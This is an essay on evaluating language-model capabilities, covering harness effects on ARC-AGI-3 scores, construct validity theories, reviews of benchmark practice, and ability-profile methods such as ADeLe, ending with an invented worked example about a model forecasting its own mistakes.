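The performance of even the most capable models still depends heavily on test conditions. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games designed to measure how efficiently a system learns something unfamiliar. Players get no instructions, so they must discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The score reflects how many actions a model needs compared with people. A model plays through a *harness*, software that sends it a description of each screen and passes back its moves.

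OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 test. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the low score to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages when the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products, one to keep the reasoning and one to summarise long records instead of cutting them. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI ran this test itself and had an obvious interest in the result.

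In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, tried a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write, while the Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long conversations. The table gives Astra's scores at some of the reasoning effort levels ARC Prize tried.

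| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best-known figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best scores with each harness and come from different effort levels. At maximum effort, the two harnesses' scores differ by 35.9 points. The adapter affected the score more than reasoning effort, since Astra scored higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort.

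The right score to use depends on what someone wants to know. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the adapter to measure how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other can be very misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how people widely compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%.

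The adapter score is the better evidence of whether Astra can learn these games. The adapter preserves what the model has worked out, and ARC Prize says it adds no information about the games. Memory features also aren't enough to win the games by themselves, because Sol scored only 38.3% with similar ones, though on a different set of games. The Standard score measures how well Astra learns when it must decide what to write down and loses the rest of its thinking. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to learn under these conditions too. The lower Standard score is the better guide for anyone who plans to use Astra without the extra memory.

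### How many excuses should a model get?

Sceptics can fairly object that it is unclear when to stop making allowances for a model's failures. If a model succeeds only with special software or a carefully worded prompt, the ability may belong to the model together with the software or the person who wrote the prompt. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, so a defender of the model could blame every failure on conditions that weren't ideal. No failure could then count against the claim that the model has the capacity.

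In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rules out harnesses built to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He allows general settings that any user can switch on, if testers report the settings and the cost. In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own programs, and Astra built tools such as a maze solver. ARC Prize credits those results to the model and its tools together, because the people it had tested had no such help.

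It can be hard to tell whether a demand is auxiliary or part of the capacity. Webb and colleagues (2023) found that models matched or beat the average person on puzzles such as "If ABC changes to ABE, what should MNO change to?" Lewis and Mitchell (2024) found that models did worse on similar puzzles with a rearranged alphabet, and concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles required counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly unless they can run code. Millière and Rathkopf agree that counting is an auxiliary demand. People have to keep count too, but they can look back at the alphabet.

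Attributing the failure to counting is acceptable because the explanation can be tested. If counting is the obstacle, a model that can run code should do well with the rearranged alphabet. If it still fails, Lewis and Mitchell's explanation becomes more likely. Researchers could also test counting separately, using the same alphabets without analogies. If a model counts well but still gets the analogies wrong, counting doesn't explain its errors.

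Help with a test may supply the ability being tested as well as remove an obstacle to showing it. To check for this, researchers can give the same help to a system that they have good reason to think lacks the capacity. If that system's score rises just as much, the help is probably supplying the ability. Researchers should also choose the prompt or software before they see the test questions, since someone who tries hundreds of prompts and reports the best one is selecting successes.

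To test theory of mind, researchers could write pairs of stories in which someone moves an object, differing only in whether a character can see the move, and check first that people find both versions easy. A model that expects everyone to be mistaken will fail when the character sees the move, and one that ignores what characters know will fail when the character doesn't. A model that can't cope with the format will probably fail both versions, as well as simple questions about where the object is now. If a model answers those simple questions correctly but still fails many of the pairs, even with time to reason, the best explanation is that it can't reliably track what other people believe.

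Millière and Rathkopf consider looking inside the model the most direct way to find out whether an auxiliary factor caused a failure. But they warn that researchers can find a circuit that seems to perform a task and yet contributes little to what the model does. Marcus also complains in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that outsiders know little about how Astra works. He finds Astra impressive, but says the key question is how robustly it can model unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, so even a score of 99.9% on them doesn't answer that question.

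## What must a test have before a broad conclusion follows from it?

A model's score on a reasoning test is useful mainly for predicting how the model will handle other problems. How well it predicts this depends on the test's construct validity, meaning how well the test measures what it is supposed to measure. Psychologists developed this idea to study qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning or openness to experience. They call these qualities *constructs*, and they disagree about what makes a test of one valid. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three influential accounts of validity and argues that the oldest suits language models best.

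### Three accounts of one claim

Suppose the designers of a benchmark claim that it measures reasoning. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from its relations to other constructs and to things people can observe. The designers would therefore start by writing down these relations, which form a *nomological network*. Freiesleben takes his example from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning above them, and a general factor at the top. Reasoning includes continuing number sequences, drawing conclusions from premises and planning several steps ahead, so a benchmark made up only of number sequences would leave out most of it. Reasoning should also correlate with working memory (holding information in mind during a task) but not with emotional intelligence. The designers'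 claim is sound if models' scores follow this pattern.

Samuel Messick and Michael Kane held that validation applies to the conclusions people draw from a score. A tax office that wants to use the benchmark to choose a model for filling in forms needs an argument that the score supports that use. It would have to show, for example, that models would score about the same on a different set of reasoning questions, and that models with higher scores make fewer mistakes on the forms. Messick would also have the office consider the ethical consequences of using the scores this way.

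Denny Borsboom's account is the most demanding. A test measures reasoning only if reasoning exists in the systems that take it and differences in reasoning cause the differences in their scores. If some models scored higher because the questions were in their training text, the differences in their scores would not measure reasoning, even if the scores correlated with every other test.

Freiesleben thinks Borsboom's standard is too hard to meet at present. Researchers have found mechanisms inside models for narrow tasks such as addition or recalling where Paris is, but nothing comparable for reasoning as a whole. He considers it too restrictive to conclude that nobody can measure reasoning in a model, since talk of capabilities helps people describe and predict what models do. He also complains that Messick and Kane's account gives little help in deciding what reasoning is. Kane himself accepted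 that conclusions about abstract constructs usually need a nomological network.

Borsboom objected that relations alone can identify few psychological terms, and that correlations are not enough, however large. Freiesleben replies that psychologists have had to use simple networks because it is hard to give the same people many tests, whereas a model can easily take hundreds. If a real cause exists, it should produce the predicted correlations, so a test that fails to show them is suspect on Borsboom's account too.

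This reply is fair, but the correlations are a weaker check for models than for people. Models' scores correlate strongly even across very different benchmarks, so a new reasoning benchmark will probably correlate with a working-memory test whatever it measures. Predictions that two scores will *not* correlate are therefore more informative. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that if scores on one mathematics test predicted scores on another no better than they predicted scores on a geography quiz, we would have no reason to speak of mathematical ability in particular.

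A failed prediction is also hard to interpret. Freiesleben mentions studies suggesting that some models reason extremely well but have very poor working memory. Either the tests are faulty or the human theory doesn't fit models, and the correlations don't show which. He would usually suspect the tests first, because benchmark design is still immature. But researchers who always blamed the tests could keep any theory, whatever the results, so they should say in advance what result would make them change the network.

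Correlations across many models also don't show how any one model gets its score. To find out, a researcher has to change something and see whether the answers change as they should. Haas and colleagues, for example, proposed swapping relevant and irrelevant details in moral cases. This approach comes closer to Borsboom's idea of a cause, and it doesn't require locating reasoning inside the model. The accounts are compatible to this extent, and Freiesleben notes that others have proposed combining them.

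### How benchmark designers do in practice

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, none later than 2024, and found 2,189 that mentioned benchmarks and language models in the title or abstract. They used a small OpenAI model to narrow these to 522. Then 29 specialists read those papers and kept the ones that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

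| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defining what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Offering evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Comparing results with benchmarks for similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Choosing at least some questions at random from a defined range | 17.1% |
| Using statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |

Almost half of the definitions concerned something whose meaning is disputed, such as "harmlessness". Designers often used whatever questions were easy to get, with 12.3% doing so entirely and another 27.0% in part. Bean and colleagues give the example of a school mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

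These percentages are approximate. When two specialists read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also did not cover benchmarks that companies release without submitting them to a conference. But the gaps are too large to be explained by disagreement between specialists, and most designers had not even compared their benchmark with similar tests, as Cronbach and Meehl's account requires.

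Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to designers:

- Define what the benchmark measures and what it leaves out.
- Measure only that, for instance by testing separately whether models can produce the required answer format.
- Choose questions that represent the whole range of the task.
- Explain the limitations of any questions taken from older tests.
- Prepare for contamination, which happens when test material gets into a model's training text, by keeping some questions back.
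- Use statistics to compare models.
- Analyse the mistakes, to see whether they come from the ability in question or from something else.
- Justify the claim that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to.

Bean and colleagues apply this list to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems that its designers also described as a probe of informal reasoning. A model has to read each problem, reason about it and do the arithmetic, so a wrong answer could come from any of the three. Models have scored markedly lower on new questions of the same kind, probably because their training data contained the original questions. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics, but they want its designers to explain how these problems relate to logical reasoning more broadly.

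### Separating ability from size

Even well-chosen questions leave another difficulty, because larger models tend to do better at almost everything. An analysis that looks for abilities behind the scores may find little more than size. Kearns tries to avoid this with what he calls the *structured capabilities model*, which has two parts:

ability = weight × log(number of parameters) + other differences between models

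score on a task = weighted sum of abilities + error

Two models of the same size can therefore differ in ability. The error term accounts for the peculiarities of a single task, such as a confusing instruction. Kearns also adjusts the scores so that they follow an S-shaped curve, which starts at the score a model would get by guessing.

Kearns fitted this to the scores of 4,395 models on 19 multiple-choice tasks, such as spotting sarcasm or keeping track of objects that people swap. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor had accounted for 72% of the shared variation. In the new analysis, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. He gives them plausible interpretations. One factor covers simple counting and parsing and appears in fairly small models, while another involves following several steps and appears mostly in the largest.

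Kearns concludes that the general factor Ilić and Gignac reported is best explained as a stand-in for model size. His own results support this only weakly. When he used the S-shaped curve without size, the dominant factor split in almost the same way, into 41%, 37% and 14%, so the split seems to come mostly from the curve. Including size did improve the balance between accuracy and simplicity on two standard measures.

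A more practical test is whether the estimated abilities predict scores on a task that was not used to estimate them. Kearns left out each of the 19 tasks in turn. He used the lower-scoring 80% of models to learn how scores on the left-out task depended on the abilities, then predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for the leading alternative and 3.56 for a prediction from model size alone.

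His method clearly improved on size alone, but its advantage over the alternative was not statistically significant. It did better on 12 of the 19 tasks. If the two methods were equally good, his would do at least that well about 18% of the time. About 70% of the difference in average error came from a single task.

### Rating tasks by what they demand

Kearns infers abilities from scores. Another approach is to choose the abilities first and then judge how much of each a question requires. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) do this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, using a system called ADeLe that rates each question on 18 scales. Some scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual the question is and how long it would take a competent person. Each scale runs from 0, for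 no demand, to 5 and above. ADeLe separately rates how hard the answer is to guess.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, using descriptions and examples for each level. On a sample of questions, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the ratings five people agreed on.

To measure a model's ability on one scale, the researchers take the questions where no other demand is higher than that scale's demand and plot the model's success rate at each level of difficulty on the scale. The model's ability is the level at which it would succeed half the time. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. Adding many more hard questions would lower its average score but leave its ability score about the same.

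Zhou and colleagues give the example of a well-known false-belief story in which Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away. Working out where Sally will look might rate 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Suppose it also rates 2 for verbal comprehension, and two models have these invented profiles:

| | Modelling minds | Verbal comprehension | Quantitative reasoning |
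|---|---|---|---|
| What the story demands | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Model A | 2.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Model B | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |

Model A has the higher average, but it falls short on the ability the story demands most. If the chance of success is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(demand − ability)) on that scale, Model A has about an 18% chance and Model B about 62%. The profile also gives a testable explanation, because Model A should do better on a story that demands less modelling of minds. The ratings would also show that this story is very common in textbooks, so a model might simply remember the answer.

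The same ratings can show what a benchmark tests. The ADeLe team compared what 14 benchmarks measured with what their designers claimed. For each benchmark, they took all the abilities that were either claimed or measured and calculated the share that were both. The highest share was 40%, and nine benchmarks scored zero, including one called "Reasoning". A benchmark whose questions require reasoning can still score zero if it has too few questions at some levels of difficulty.

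### How well the profiles predict

For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to predict from a question's ratings whether the model would answer correctly. They then compared the program's predictions for pairs of questions, one that the model got right and one that it got wrong. For GPT-4o, the program gave the correctly answered question the higher chance of success in 88% of pairs when it had been trained on other questions from the same tasks, and in 85% when it had not been trained on those tasks. Guessing would give 50%. Averaged over the 15 models, the figure fell only from 82% to 80% on new tasks. They report that predictors that used the text of the questions did substantially worse on new tasks.

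This is some of the best evidence that a description of a model's abilities can predict its success on unfamiliar tasks. But the evidence is limited to text questions from existing benchmarks, most of which required no modelling of other minds. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful ones have appeared since.

Good predictions also don't prove that the 18 scales correspond to 18 real abilities. The ADeLe Team reports that the initial choice of abilities matters little, as long as researchers use actual results to work out which ones are relevant. If quite different lists predict about equally well, we can't tell which list is right from how well they predict. This should matter to a philosopher who wants to know whether the model reasons, though it may not matter to a company choosing a model.

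### Do lists of human abilities suit models?

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) rely on a human list in *A Definition of AGI*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as capable as people across the whole range of mental work. As the ADeLe Team describes it, their definition takes its categories from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory and turns a system's results into a single percentage. (The ADeLe Team is promoting a rival approach.)

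Freiesleben gives the best argument for starting with a theory of human abilities. People who hear that a model reasons well will expect of it what they would expect of a person who reasons well, so a test should check whether the model meets those expectations. A list of human abilities is also less likely to leave one out just because existing benchmarks don't cover it.

Kearns thinks it is a mistake to apply the whole human theory to language models. People have no parameter count that predicts their scores, and they have not read most of the test questions in advance. The structure of human abilities is stable over time, whereas developers replace their models every few months. Ilić and Gignac could not separate several of the human theory's abilities in models' scores. Zhou and colleagues left working memory and processing speed out of ADeLe because these concepts are not very informative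 about AI systems. In the *Nature* version of their work, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) add that every such list of abilities, including their own, reflects a culture.

A single percentage can hide missing abilities. If a test weights ten abilities equally, a model that scores 80% on each gets the same 80% overall as one that scores 100% on eight and zero on two. But the second model would be useless for any job that needed either of the missing abilities. Gaps that large are unusual in people, so an average is a better guide to a person's individual abilities than to a model's.

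A human list is therefore a good source of questions to ask about a model, but it can mislead people who use it to assume the answers, for example that a model which reasons like an expert must also remember like one.

### Building a case for one claim

Suppose a developer claims that its model can predict its own mistakes, and a company wants to rely on that ability to decide which work to give the model. The figures in this example are invented.

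A broad claim must first be defined so that a result could contradict it. One test of the claim that a model can predict its own mistakes is to ask it for its chance of success before each task, in a separate conversation. It should give higher chances to the tasks it goes on to solve than to those it fails, and its average forecast should match its success rate. The models Barkan tested often met the first condition but were badly overconfident. Because the claim is about the model's own mistakes, the model must also forecast them better than an outsider could.

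The researchers then choose 2,000 tasks at random from ten fields, such as law, programming and translation, with equal numbers at each level of difficulty. If they used only multiplication, a model that had learnt that long numbers are hard would seem able to forecast its mistakes in general. They write many of the tasks from scratch, so that the model cannot have seen them. The model attempts each task several times, because it may succeed once and fail the next time.

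Suppose the model predicts an average success rate of 66% and achieves 64%. Suppose also that, when we pair a task it solves with one it fails, it gives the solved task a higher chance of success in 86% of pairs. These results alone wouldn't show that the model has special insight into its own abilities, because hard tasks often look hard to everyone. ADeLe's program ranked 88% of such pairs correctly for GPT-4o without access to the model's internal states.

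The researchers therefore need to compare the model's forecasts with forecasts from outsiders. They train a program like ADeLe's on the model's past results and give the same record to a different model. They also ask a closely related model for forecasts, since similarity can be mistaken for self-knowledge. If the program also reached 86%, the evidence would show only that the model can recognise difficult tasks. Suppose instead that the program ranks 81% of pairs correctly, the related model 80% and the different model 78%. With 2,000 tasks, the model's five-point lead over the program is unlikely to be due to chance.

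The model might still be repeating something it learnt about itself during training. To check, the researchers train it further in one field, without mentioning its abilities, until it makes far fewer mistakes there. Its forecasts should then rise in that field and stay about the same in the others. If they don't change, they probably come from a fixed description of the model rather than its present abilities.

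Finally, the researchers predict that in a new kind of work, such as checking insurance claims, the model will choose which cases to attempt better than the program would. The payoffs are the same as in the earlier example of overconfidence, 1 point for a success and a loss of 2 for a failure, so the model should decline any case where its chance of success is below two-thirds. If it attempted all 300 new cases, it would get 180 right and 120 wrong, for a loss of 60 points. Using its own forecasts, it takes 170 cases and gets 150 right, for a gain of 110. Using the program's forecasts, it also takes 170 but gets 140 right, for a gain of 80.

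These results would justify relying on the model's forecasts for written work with checkable answers, but would not show that it can predict which of its advice a user will later regret. If the program had chosen the better cases, the company should have used it, even if the model had information about itself that the program lacked.
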